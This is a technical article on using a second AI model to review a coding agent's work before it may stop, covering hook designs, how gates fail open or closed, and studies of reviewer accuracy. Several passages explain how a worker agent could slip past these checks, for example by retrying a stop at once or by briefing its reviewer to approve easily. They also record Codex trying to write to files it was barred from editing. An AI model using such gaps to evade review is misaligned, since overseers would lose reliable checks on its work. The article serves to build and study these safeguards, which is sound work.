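But the hook enforces very little. It tracks two phases, one for the task and one for addressing the review. In the second phase, the hook lets the worker stop without reading a verdict, so a worker that never ran the script, or ran it and rejected every finding, could stop at its second attempt. One catalogue of Claude Code tools says the plugin repeats the cycle until Codex approves, but Husain describes one review and no approval. The plugin guarantees only a request for a review, which may be enough for a user who plans to read the findings anyway.

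### lanes and the approved file tree

The lanes plugin also has the worker start the review, but the plugin controls what counts as an approval. It uses three model sessions. The main session runs Fable, an Anthropic model, and writes a specification that must include a command for proving the result. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, writes the code through Codex. A second Fable session then reads the diff and the reports and answers approve, revise or reject. The reviewer comes from a different company than the model that wrote the code, but the same model wrote the specification, so if the first Fable session misunderstood the request, the second may too.

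A hook reads the verdict from the reviewer's own transcript, so the main session can't pass the review just by stating that the reviewer approved. The user can also approve by hand with a command in their terminal, which the plugin blocks Claude from running.

After an approval, the plugin stores a hash of the file tree, a short code computed from the files' contents. In practice, any change to the files produces a different hash. Each time the worker tries to stop, the hook recomputes the hash and blocks if it differs from the approved one, so an edit made after the review invalidates the approval. If the worker has only answered a question without changing any files, the hashes match and the turn ends without another review. The hash covers only files, so it wouldn't catch a push to the wrong branch.

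The developer lists several weaknesses in this scheme. A large one is that the hook lets the worker stop if it tries again immediately after a block, so that it can ask the user a question. The rule that nothing is finished without approval therefore applies only to the first attempt to stop in each turn. The main session also writes the reviewer's instructions and could ask for an easy approval, and only a prompt tells the reviewer to refuse such a request. The developer calls the plugin a guardrail against a hurried session and does not claim that it would stop an adversarial one. The plugin had one star on GitHub, so few people have probably tested these claims.

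### Reviews in the background

All of these gates keep the worker waiting while the reviewer reads. OpenRouter's *Automatic Code Review* documents an alternative called redline, which runs the review in the background. OpenRouter sells access to models from many companies, and the design sends both agents' requests through its service. The document gives three objections to running a full review inside a Stop hook. The review can take minutes, during which the user sees no progress and can't cancel it. The hook also fires after replies that changed no code, and a second review can start while the first is still running.

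The first objection is the strongest. OpenAI's README makes a similar point about its own review commands and generally recommends running them in the background. A synchronous hook can meet the second objection by checking for changes first and exiting if there are none. The third should rarely arise within one session, because the worker can't try to stop again while it is waiting for the hook.

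In redline, the Stop hook runs a check that takes less than a second. It uses git to list each file with uncommitted changes and how many lines changed. If the list differs from the last one, the hook blocks the worker from finishing once and gives it the list, with instructions to start a Codex review in the background if the changes are substantial. The worker can then end its turn, and the user can keep working. When the review is done, the worker assesses the findings and tells the user about any problems.

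The published code has gaps because it relies on a summary. If a repair rewrites lines that had already changed, the file names and line counts can stay the same, and the hook will treat the new code as old. If the worker commits everything before it stops, the hook finds no uncommitted changes and raises nothing. The hook also saves the summary before the worker decides anything, so if the worker wrongly dismisses a change as trivial, the hook won't raise it again until the summary changes. OpenRouter mentions a different limit, that the review covers all uncommitted work, including changes from before the current turn.

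Claude Code can also run a command hook in the background if the developer sets "async": true. Such a hook can't block, because the worker has moved on by the time it finishes. Its output normally waits for the next turn of the conversation, but with the asyncRewake setting, a hook that exits with code 2 wakes the worker immediately. In a scripted run without a user, Claude Code shuts down any async hook still running when the session ends, so a slow review would be lost.

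Background review suits a developer who is present and will read the findings. It works badly when a person or program uses the worker's code as soon as the turn ends, because the review may report faults too late. A recorded diff is useful because the worker may also edit files while the reviewer is reading them.

The table compares who controls the review in each design. In every one of them, the repair itself is still up to the worker.

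| Design | Reviewing model | Who starts the review | What code enforces | What depends on the worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt hook | a Claude model, by default the one for background jobs | Claude Code, at each stop | a negative answer blocks, unless marked impossible | an honest final message |
| /goal | Claude Code's small, fast model | Claude Code, after each turn while a goal is set | "not yet met" continues the work | showing proof in the conversation |
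| Agent hook | a Claude subagent | Claude Code, at each stop | a negative answer blocks | little, since the reviewer can open the files |
| Codex plugin | the model in the user's Codex settings | the Stop hook | BLOCK: refuses the stop | little, since the hook calls Codex itself |
| review-loop | Codex, with up to four subagents | the worker, on the hook's instruction | one block per task | running the review and accepting its findings |
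| lanes | a fresh Fable session | the worker | the first stop in a turn fails unless the files match the approved hash | briefing the reviewer fairly and not retrying at once |
| redline | Codex, in the background | the worker, if it finds the changes substantial | one block for each new summary of changes | deciding on a review, starting it and reporting the findings |

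## When the review does not run or returns nothing usable

The reviewer may run out of time, hit a rate limit, crash halfway or reply with something that isn't a verdict. The sketch of a gate with its own limit did not account for these cases. When one occurs, a gate can either let the worker finish, which is called failing open, or keep it from finishing, which is called failing closed.

If a gate fails open, unreviewed work looks the same as work that passed. If it fails closed, it sends the worker back even though the code may need no fixes, and the worker may change correct code to try to pass. *claude code stop hook cap* describes a team that had the second problem because its faulty gate kept blocking.

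Model calls can also fail in long streaks. METR's *Runbook* describes an incident in METR's own infrastructure, unrelated to stop hooks, in which 25% of about 297,000 model calls timed out on METR's side. The gateway carrying the calls logged them as completed normally, and on three occasions the problem went unnoticed for about ten hours. An affected process would work perfectly for hours and then lose 50–100% of its calls. A gate that failed open during such a period could let every turn of a session through unreviewed, while the provider's records showed successful reviews.

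### How Claude Code handles a failed hook

Claude Code fails open on a Stop event, meaning that the turn ends if the hook fails. A command hook has 600 seconds by default on most events. If it takes longer, Claude Code cancels it and discards its output, and the turn ends. The turn also ends if the script crashes, prints invalid JSON or never starts because its path is mistyped. With an HTTP hook, the turn ends if the server is down or returns an error status.

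A correct block can still fail to take effect if the user's shell profile prints a greeting at startup. The greeting appears before the hook's JSON, so Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text.

Since version 2.1.295, a developer can set "onFailure" to "block" on a command or HTTP hook, which gives a failure the same effect as exit code 2. If a hook that screens shell commands can't start, for example, Claude Code refuses the command. The setting works for many other events but has no effect on Stop, SubagentStop, TaskCompleted or TeammateIdle hooks. Anthropic explains that exit code 2 on these events sends Claude back to work, and "Claude can't repair a hook that won't run". This is a good reason when the hook's path is wrong, because every further attempt would fail the same way. It is a weaker reason for a timeout, since a second attempt might succeed.

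A developer who wants a Stop gate to fail closed must therefore write the script to detect a failed review and print an ordinary block. The script's limit on the review must be shorter than Claude Code's limit on the hook, so that the script is still running when the review times out. With the default hook limit of 600 seconds, a script that gives the reviewer eight minutes has two minutes left to report a timeout. *codex skill (gstack) (part 2)*, a set of instructions for calling Codex from Claude Code, nests its limits in this way, with 660 seconds for the outer call and 600 for the wrapper inside it.

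*kkamak*, a Claude Code plugin by the developer th-yoo, applies the same rule to a gate that runs tests instead of a model. If a user sets a longer time limit for the tests than the hook has, recent versions shorten it. A check that times out counts as failed and can block the worker. If the gate can't start the check three times in a row, it stops checking for the rest of the session and notifies the user.

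A script that fails to start can't report the failure, though. The plugin needs a program called Bun, and if Claude Code can't find it, the hook never runs and the user sees nothing. The README warns that a gate that never loaded looks exactly like a check that always passes. It advises users to configure a check that is bound to fail, edit a file and see whether the gate blocks the worker. The equivalent test for a review gate is to temporarily replace the reviewer with a script that always returns a block. Planting a bug would be a poorer test, because a working reviewer might miss it.

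### A gate meant to fail closed

According to the independent April 2026 account of OpenAI's plugin, *codex-plugin-cc*, the review gate blocks Claude from finishing if the review times out or fails. So if Codex is unavailable, Claude can't finish normally until the user turns off the gate or a limit on repeated blocks takes effect.

Whether the gate blocks on a timeout also depends on the time limit in its hook settings. The review has a limit of 15 minutes (900 seconds), but Claude Code's default limit for the hook is 10 minutes (600 seconds). Unless the plugin sets the hook's limit above 15 minutes, Claude Code may cancel the script before it can report the timeout, and the gate fails open, letting the agent finish. Under the default, the gate would also lose any review that took between 10 and 15 minutes, even one that had found a serious fault. The account gives the review's limit but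 not the hook's, so its description is most reliable for failures that happen early, such as an immediate error from Codex.

An error in the script can have the same effect. In April 2026, a contributor proposed a fix for an error that can occur when the plugin's gate script reads its input and the operating system has no data ready (D2758695161, 2026). If uncaught, this error normally ends a Node.js program with exit code 1, which Claude Code doesn't treat as a block. The proposed fix avoids the crash by having the script continue with an empty input. But the input normally includes the worker's final message, so the review could run without the claim it is supposed to check.

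Failing closed also lets minor technical faults hold up the worker. According to the account, one bug caused the plugin's parser to break on terminal formatting codes in Codex's output. The plugin can also run only one streaming request to Codex at a time and answers others with a "busy" error. A gate that fires during a background review might receive that error and block Claude even though nobody has found a problem in the code.

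The reason given for the block should make this clear to the worker. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer with the same problem, though it checks Codex's proposed actions rather than finished turns. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. A stop gate could likewise tell the worker that the review timed out and there are no findings to act on.

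### "No finding" and "no review"

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, studied how software can mistake a failed review for a clean one. They worked with OpenTerminalAgent, Xu's program for running coding agents from several companies. After one agent delivers its answer, an agent from another company reviews it. The review is advisory, not a blocking gate, so the reviewer can't send the first agent back to work. But the program still has to determine whether a review took place.

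An initial pilot produced 20 pairs of answers and reviews from 23 attempts. An agent had written the tasks, all read-only analysis of a single codebase, such as locating a bug or finding gaps in the tests. In 8 of the 20 turns (40%), the reviewer had at least one material finding, meaning that accepting it would substantively improve the answer, for example by correcting a false technical claim. The 95% confidence interval runs from 19.1% to 63.9%, so the pilot gives little evidence of how often reviews are useful in general. It also didn't test whether the reviews improved anyone's code.

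A fresh Claude Opus 5 subagent judged each turn once, with authorship hidden, to decide which findings were material. It had to check factual claims against the source code. It judged findings material in 2 of the 10 turns where Claude reviewed Codex and in 6 of the 10 where Codex reviewed Claude. A judge biased towards Claude would probably have produced the opposite pattern. But the tasks and answers also differed between the two groups, so the results don't show that Codex is the better reviewer.

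The other 12 turns had no material finding, but that result is meaningful only if the reviewer worked properly in all of them. If 5 of those 12 reviews had failed, the reviewer would have made a material finding in 8 of 15 valid reviews (53%) rather than 8 of 20 (40%), and five users would wrongly believe that a second model had checked their answers.

Recording failed reviews as reviews without findings would also distort Xu and Chen's next study, because skipping reviews would look safer than it is. The study tests whether a small model can predict when a review isn't worth running, based only on information such as the type of task and the length of the answer.

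Logs therefore need to record the two cases separately, not just list the turns the gate let through. In *kkamak*'s log, the "accepted" field is true whenever the turn was allowed to end, even if the tests kept failing until the gate stopped blocking. Only a second field, "gateExhausted", shows the difference. hamelsmu's review-loop logs Codex's exit code and running time, so a user can at least discover a failed review afterwards.

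### Three false successes

To test how their program handled failures, Xu and Chen replaced the reviewer with a simulated process and gave it a 300,000-character input. The results in the table were the same for the code that reads Claude's answers and the code that reads Codex's.

| Simulated failure | Result before the repair | Result after the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewer receives 1%, 50%, 99% or all but one character of the input, then reports no problems | completed review, in all four cases | input delivery failed |
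| The review is cancelled after its output has arrived but before its process has fully ended | completed review | cancelled |
| The reviewer prints a well-formed verdict, but its process exits with an error code | completed review | process crash |

Truncated input is the clearest case. A reviewer that receives only 1% of the material can accurately report that it found no problems, and its answer looks the same as a verdict on the whole. Under the repaired rule, a review is invalid if even one character of the input is missing. This is strict, but it means the program doesn't have to determine which missing text was important.

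Xu and Chen found the error-code fault only after they had begun collecting data for the next study, and every version of the program they had used to collect it had the fault. They had not recorded each review's exit code, so they couldn't tell whether any of their results were affected. They set aside all 25 completed records and 2 pending ones and started again. By 7 October 2026 they had eight new records, all with exit codes.

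These tests show that the faults existed and that the repairs work in the simulated cases, but not how often such failures occur in normal use. The program is closed-source, so outsiders can't inspect the faults or the repairs. Other gates may have different faults.

In a separate test with the real agents, Xu and Chen gave each reviewer five disposable repositories and told it to write to files in them. Claude had no tools for writing. Codex tried to write in all five of its repositories, but its read-only mode blocked every attempt. None of the ten repositories changed. This supports restricting a reviewer's tools, since Codex would evidently have edited the files if it could.

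### Two plugins that delegated the same review

A review can also fail because the reviewer delegates it to another agent. Sendbird's *cc-plugin-codex v1.4.2* describes this happening to users who had installed both a plugin that lets Claude Code call Codex and one that lets Codex call Claude Code. When Claude Code asked Codex for a review, the new Codex session loaded the user's normal settings, including the plugin for calling Claude Code, and Codex used it to delegate the review back. The two assistants passed the work between them for minutes, and the review returned a narration of what was happening instead of findings.

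A gate that checked only whether the reviewer had returned text would have accepted this as a review. Sendbird's fix marks Codex sessions that Claude Code has started. In a marked session, the plugin blocks Codex from delegating a review and tells it to do the work itself. If the mark is missing, the plugin allows delegation, even in a session that Claude Code started.

The same release changed Sendbird's own review gate, which has Claude check Codex's work at the end of a turn. The plugin records a starting point whenever the user submits a prompt. The gate used to run a full review if there was no starting point. Now it skips the review, on the assumption that no user prompt started the session. This avoids pointless reviews in automated sessions, but if the plugin failed to save the starting point of a turn that a user did start, the gate would skip that turn too.

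### When a verdict counts

The following sketch replaces the single review call in the earlier gate. It accepts a verdict only if every condition holds.

```text
run the reviewer with a time limit shorter than the hook's

the verdict counts only if:
    the reviewer received the complete input
    it finished in time and nobody cancelled it
    its process exited with code 0
    its answer is ALLOW, or BLOCK with at least one finding
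    the model that answered is the one the gate requested
    the files have not changed since the review began

if the verdict counts:
    log the verdict
    allow the stop, or block it with the findings
otherwise:
    log "no review" and the cause
    warn the user that this turn was not reviewed
    let the turn end
```

The condition about the model comes from another problem Xu and Chen found. Their records showed the model they had configured but not the one that had answered. They now save the name each agent reports, along with the exit code, the start and end times, and whether the complete input arrived. If a required field is missing or doesn't match, the attempt doesn't count.

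When there is no valid verdict, this sketch fails open but warns the user. That is reasonable when a person is watching, since they can rerun the review. In an unattended run, nobody may see the warning, so whatever merges or deploys the code should first check the log for a valid verdict on those exact files. It can then hold the code until a review succeeds, without sending the worker back to a problem it can't fix.

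## What a separate reviewer catches and how much it improves the work

A valid verdict shows that a second model examined the work, but not that the work improved. The reviewer may miss a fault, or the worker may fail to fix one that the reviewer found. To measure the benefit, researchers have to run the same tasks with and without a review and grade the worker's final output.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues at Cornell University and Alibaba, does this for 17 ways of checking an agent's work. In the paper, "completion gates" are self-checks, and only "independent review" uses a separate reviewer.

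### How the experiment worked

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models as workers: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5. The tasks came from two public benchmarks with automatic graders. They used 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which are jobs done through a command line, such as setting up a web server. They also used about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, in which the agent must fix a real reported issue in an open-source project. They planned for each worker to attempt each task three times under each design, and also with no added checking as a baseline.

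Two of the 17 designs add instructions at the start, three send reminders during the work, eight are self-checks and four use a separate reviewer. The reviewer was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a fairly cheap model. It started in a fresh context with the task and the worker's changes. It could run commands in the worker's live workspace but was told not to change the work.

The prompt tells the reviewer to list the task's requirements, weight them by importance, and check each one by running the program. Reading the code and finding no faults doesn't count as proof. The reviewer then returns a JSON object with a yes or no, feedback for the worker, and the evidence for each requirement. It may approve only if tests it ran show that the requirements hold.

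If the reviewer objects, the worker receives the feedback and continues. When the worker next tries to finish, the harness lets it stop without another review. Anthropic's short script for Stop hooks has the same limitation.

The self-checks also act once. Some prompt the worker to reread or run its changes. Others reject the work with the message "An automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete." No such pass has taken place, and the harness sends the message to every worker that reaches this point, whether its work is right or wrong.

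### Gains and costs

The table gives each group's range of average gains over the baseline, in percentage points of tasks solved. Costs are multiples of the baseline cost and include the review and any repairs.

| When and how the work is checked | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
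| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Self-check at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 if it rejects the work | 1.48–1.56 if it rejects the work |
| Separate reviewer | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

On Terminal-Bench, the best review design raised the share of solved tasks from 55.1% to 64.6% with one cheap review, though the workers still failed more than a third of the time. On SWE-bench, the best design raised it from 70.9% to 77.5%.

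The separate reviewer was also safer. The paper tests each design with seven workers on two benchmarks. By a count of its tables, self-checks lowered a worker's score in 27 of 112 cases, and reviews did so in 5 of 56. Many of these drops are small enough to be chance, since a worker's score varies by roughly 1.2 points from run to run. But a self-check can also directly cause a failure. In one run, Kimi-K2.7-Code had set up a server that publishes two branches of a repository. When told to recheck its work, it pushed test content to both branches, left it there and failed the task.

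On SWE-bench, the case for a separate reviewer rests more on cost than on accuracy. The best self-check there gained 6.2 points, almost as much as the best review. The average for the reviews also depends heavily on Kimi-K2.7-Code, which gained about 17 points from them. Without Kimi, the four review designs would average between +1.9 and +4.8 points, and the best self-check would beat them all at +6.7. (This is arithmetic on the paper's table.)

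That self-check, also the best on Terminal-Bench, has a feature that a Stop hook can't reproduce. If the worker hasn't tried to finish after 80% of its time, the harness rejects the work while there is still time to fix it. Without that feature, between 7% and 50% of runs on Terminal-Bench never reached the self-check, depending on the model and the message. Among the self-checks that wait for the worker to stop, the best gained 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 5.3 on SWE-bench.

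The rejecting self-checks add so much work because they give the worker nothing specific to fix. On Terminal-Bench, workers took a median of 12 to 19 further steps after a plain rejection, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to inspect their changes. They also changed files in 86–96% of the rejected runs. With a separate reviewer, the worker stops if its work passes and gets feedback on what to repair if it fails.

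The increase in cost was small partly because the reviewer was cheap. Its output cost $1.19 per million tokens, compared with $3.58 to $5.37 for five of the seven workers. A team that used its most expensive model as the reviewer would see a larger increase.

Zhang and colleagues also tried 18 visual tasks, such as a playable game and an interactive lamp. Human raters compared each result with the baseline version without knowing which was which. The four review designs won more often than they lost, by margins of 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points. The one self-check tested had a margin of 2.7 points. Most of the review designs' advantage came from Qwen3.8-Max, whose margins ranged from 71 to 92 points. For the other six workers, margins averaged about 4 to 13 points, calculated from the paper's table.

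*Vestrum* (2026), a separate study of agent harnesses, also found little benefit from final self-checks. It tried stop gates that consulted the agent's own record of its work once per session, using Claude Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench tasks. The study summarizes the result as "acted once; moved nothing", and the harness it tested did not include the gates.

### Three reviews in detail

Zhang and colleagues published records of a few runs to show how a review can help or fail. In a task called regex-log, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that extracts dates from log lines containing an IP address. In the baseline run, its pattern worked only if the address came before the date. The model's own tests mostly used that order, and all 39 of the final ones passed, but the grader rejected the result.

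In the reviewed run, the worker made the same mistake. The reviewer tested the worker's pattern on the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1" and got no match. It reported that seven of eight requirements were met and gave this line as the counterexample. The worker's first repair still failed on that line, but the worker kept debugging, saved a corrected pattern and passed.

In another run, MiniMax-M2.5 found the same fault by checking its own work. After a plain rejection, it ran 26 more tests, all of which passed, before it tried a line with the date first. So the worker could find the fault once it had a reason to keep looking, but the reviewer had the advantage of supplying the failing line directly.

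The second task, cobol-modernization, required a Python version of a program written in COBOL, an old business language. The program transfers money between accounts and stores each balance in a field of exactly ten characters. The worker, Qwen3.7-Max, compared its version with the original on valid and invalid transactions and found no difference. The reviewer then tested a transfer larger than the payer's balance. The Python version wrote the negative balance with a minus sign, which the original's unsigned field leaves out, so the record became one character too long. The worker reproduced the difference, changed how it wrote numbers and passed. In the baseline run, the worker declared success after its own comparisons but failed.

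In the third case, the reviewer was right, but the task still failed. GLM-5.2 had to write a function that runs several jobs at once and lets them clean up if the user cancels. The reviewer cancelled some jobs and reported that the cleanup started but never finished. The run reached its 45-minute limit before the worker had completed a repair. A gate that reviews work near a deadline therefore needs to leave time for the repair as well as the review.

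### What the reviewer should see

The four review designs differ in what the reviewer saw and how it was told to build its checklist. It saw either just the task and the worker's changes, or those plus the full trajectory, meaning the worker's reasoning, messages and actions. In a task-first review, it built the checklist from the task alone. In a claim-guided review, it also added each of the worker's claims and assumptions and tried to prove them false.

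| What the reviewer received | Source of its checklist | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes | the task | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Changes | the task and the worker's claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Full trajectory | the task | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Full trajectory | the task and the worker's claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |

The UT Austin slides warned that the worker's account of its own work could anchor the reviewer. These results neither confirm nor rule that out. Showing the reviewer the trajectory was associated with larger gains on Terminal-Bench, but on SWE-bench it helped one form of review and hurt the other. On the visual tasks, reviewers that saw only the changes did better. Listing the worker's claims made no consistent difference. Averaged over the two coding benchmarks, the four designs gained between 5.5 and 7.3 points, which is too close to show which is best.

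Cost is a clearer basis for deciding what to show the reviewer. Reviews that included the trajectory cost 29–43% more, and Zhang and colleagues recommend showing only the task and the changes by default. That default is less suited to catching skipped work.

### More rounds or more reviewers

Zhang and colleagues also tested repeated and parallel reviews on Terminal-Bench, using claim-guided reviews of the changes. In the repeated version, the reviewer rechecked the work after each repair and could see its earlier checklist and feedback. In the parallel version, several reviewers checked the same work without seeing one another's findings, and any objection sent the work back.

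| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One reviewer, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One reviewer, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two reviewers, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four reviewers, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

The multi-round versions come closest to a real review gate because they check the repairs. The second round added 2.9 points and the next two added only 0.5, so a gate that blocks at most two or three times would probably get most of the benefit. Four parallel reviewers did nearly as well as four rounds and cost 19% less, because the worker received all the findings at once and made one set of repairs.

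Results varied widely between the workers in these averages. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%, a drop of about two runs.

In later rounds, the reviewer also has to recognise which faults the worker has already fixed. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on multi-round code reviews and found that the models often mistook resolved defects for new ones. In a gate, that mistake would send the worker back to fix a defect it had already resolved.

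### How far the gains carry over

The reviewer, Qwen3.7-Plus, belongs to the same model family as two of the workers. If a reviewer tends to miss its own family's mistakes, those two workers should have gained less than the others. Averaged over the four review designs, they gained more on Terminal-Bench, about 12.6 points compared with 5.7 for the other five workers, but less on SWE-bench, 2.6 points compared with 6.5. These averages are calculated from the paper's tables, and the study did not test the effect of family.

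Other explanations fit both results. On Terminal-Bench, the two Qwen workers also gained far more from self-checks, which involved no separate reviewer (about 9.5 points against 1.4), so they may respond well to any prompt to check their work. On SWE-bench, Kimi's large gain accounts for much of the difference. Testing this properly requires giving different reviewers the same faulty work, as *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) did with planted errors.

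Zhang and colleagues chose the Terminal-Bench tasks after a trial with four of the workers, to get a balance of tasks that these workers usually solved, sometimes solved and usually failed. They also adjusted the SWE-bench set after seeing the baseline results, to include tasks with room for improvement. This is a sensible way to compare designs, but a team whose agent already succeeds at nearly everything has less to gain from a reviewer.

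None of the workers is a Claude or GPT model, the kind most users of Claude Code and Codex run. A stronger worker would probably leave fewer faults, and the rest might be harder for a cheap reviewer to find. The reviewer also had a shell and instructions to test everything by running it, so the results provide little evidence about prompt hooks, whose models have no tools.

### Which faults reviewers find

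Zhang and colleagues measured whether tasks succeeded, not which kinds of fault the reviewer caught. Code review benchmarks give better evidence on that because they test the reviewer on changes with known bugs.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a large benchmark called CRBugBench. (This is a different paper from the study of unfaithful work reports.) It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from a large company's private code. In about half of the open-source tasks, human reviewers caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the rest it was found only afterwards. The reviewing model can search the repository and run code, and nobody tells it that there is a bug. A review succeeds if a panel of three other model calls judges that one of its top five findings describes the known bug.

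Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 71.9% of the open-source tasks. It found 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, found 47.7% overall, so results for older reviewers go out of date quickly.

Some faults were much easier to find than others. Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant:

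- Reviewers had 2.6 times the odds of finding a bug if it was visible in the diff, compared with one that required knowledge of other files, of the project or of how the program behaves when it runs. (Odds are the chance of finding the bug divided by the chance of missing it.)
- Severe bugs had 1.9 times the odds of less severe ones.
- Usability bugs had less than half the odds of bugs in what the program computes or does.
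- Large changes, and changes that mixed source code with tests or configuration, lowered the odds.
- In a change meant to fix a bug, the odds of finding another bug were about half of those in a new feature.

The last result matters for tasks like the auth.ts example, where the worker repairs one fault and introduces another. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reviewer focuses on whether the fix is plausible and less on what else it changed. A gate's prompt could counter this by including a separate question about whether the change has broken or removed anything. The result for large changes is one reason to review each turn and not only the whole pull request.

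Reviewers usually looked in the right file but often missed the bug. Across the six strongest models, 95.6% of reviews opened the file with the bug and 80.2% reported something about that file, but only 56.2% identified the bug. The reviewers ran code in 8% of their steps. In one task from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do. A test could have shown that the code did something else. Zhang and colleagues' prompt addresses this weakness by allowing only evidence from running the program.

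On the company's private code, success rates fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. A gate on a large private codebase is therefore likely to miss more bugs than the headline figure suggests, and the reviewer may need project documentation.

A thorough review also takes time and money. Claude Opus 5 took 9.8 minutes on average and cost $2.97 per review. In Zhang and colleagues' study, an entire worker run with one review cost less than a sixth of that. Many such reviews would exceed Claude Code's default time limit for a command hook. GPT-5.6 Sol took about four to five minutes and found fewer bugs.

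A reviewer that sees only the diff can do much worse. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 174 pull requests, each with a known bug, without letting them use tools or run code. The best model found about a third of the bugs, even after criticising and revising its own review. With that revision step, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones. CRBugBench also found that severe bugs are easier to catch.

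Much of the gap between one third and 71.9% may come from differences in the models and the bugs rather than from tools. Both studies tested GPT-5 mini. It found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 using only the diff. In CRBugBench, where it could search the whole repository, it found 33.4% of the bugs that had escaped human review. The two sets of bugs differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

A review can also contain mostly useful comments and still miss important bugs. In CR-Bench-v2, judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such reviewers should assist people and not decide alone what gets merged. Less depends on a stop gate's decision, since a person can still review the work after the turn ends, but the gate's approval is equally weak evidence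 that no bug remains.

Neither benchmark covers work that is incomplete or that contradicts its own plan. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) gives some idea of what reviewers report in such work. In its workflow, Claude writes specifications, plans and task lists before it starts on the deliverable, and a fresh Claude reviewer checks each document against a fixed list of defects. In four projects, the reviewer reported 75 problems serious enough to block the next step. The most common were unproven technical claims (15), subjective acceptance criteria (11), checks that nobody could run as written (9) and earlier decisions missing from the specification (8). Only a few were contradictions within a document or with the project's recorded lessons.

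The first review produced a blocking finding for 15 of 20 documents. Abdo and Brom had no independent record of the defects, so they can't say how many findings were right or how many defects the reviewer missed. The reviewer was also looking for these defects because they were on its list. Still, the list shows how to direct a reviewer towards omissions, which are hard to notice in a diff.

Reviewers do worst when the work rests on a false assumption. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten recent models on pairs of implementations of the same request, one correct and one wrong. Seven of the models, including four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Each model judged both implementations correctly in only 4–19% of the pairs.

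Such code may be well written and do what its author intended, so the reviewer has little to object to unless it questions the assumption. In regex-log, the worker also wrongly assumed that the address always comes before the date, but the task's wording contradicted this and a single test line could expose it. When the request doesn't show whether an assumption is correct, the reviewer needs another source, such as the project's documentation or an answer from the user.

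## Why a reviewer misses the same faults as the worker

A reviewer can miss a fault by chance or because it tends to overlook faults of that kind. A second review will probably catch a fault missed by chance, but if the reviewer tends to overlook that kind of fault, a second review by the same model will probably miss it again. The worker and reviewer share a blind spot when the worker tends to make the kinds of fault that the reviewer tends to miss.

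### What a shared blind spot does to the numbers

Suppose a worker leaves a fault in 30 of 100 tasks, and a reviewer misses 57.5% of faults on average. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 17.25 faulty tasks that get past the review. That estimate is correct only if this worker's faults are no harder for the reviewer to find than other faults.

Let w be the chance that the worker leaves a given fault in its work, and r the chance that the reviewer misses that fault if it is there. For this one fault, the chance of escaping both is w times r. The average over all the faults that could occur is

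E[wr] = E[w]E[r] + Cov(w, r)

E is an average. Cov(w, r), the covariance, is positive if the faults the worker often leaves are mostly ones the reviewer often misses, and negative if they are mostly ones the reviewer catches. Multiplying the two averages leaves this term out.

Suppose 50 of the 100 tasks can produce an ordinary fault, which the reviewer misses with probability 0.20, and the other 50 can produce a blind-spot fault, which it misses with probability 0.95. A worker that fails on 30% of each kind of task makes 15 ordinary faults and 15 blind-spot faults, and the reviewer misses 3 + 14.25 = 17.25 of them on average. A second worker fails on 10% of the ordinary tasks and 50% of the blind-spot tasks. It also makes 30 faults, but 25 of them are in the blind spot, and the reviewer misses 24.75 on average. For this second worker, the covariance across tasks between its failure rate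 and the reviewer's miss rate is 0.075, which accounts for the 7.5 additional missed faults over 100 tasks. A team that knew only each worker's overall failure rate and the reviewer's average score on a balanced benchmark couldn't tell these two workers apart.

This reasoning comes from research on safety-critical software in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models the case where some inputs are harder than others. The versions then tend to fail together on the hard inputs, even if the teams never communicate.

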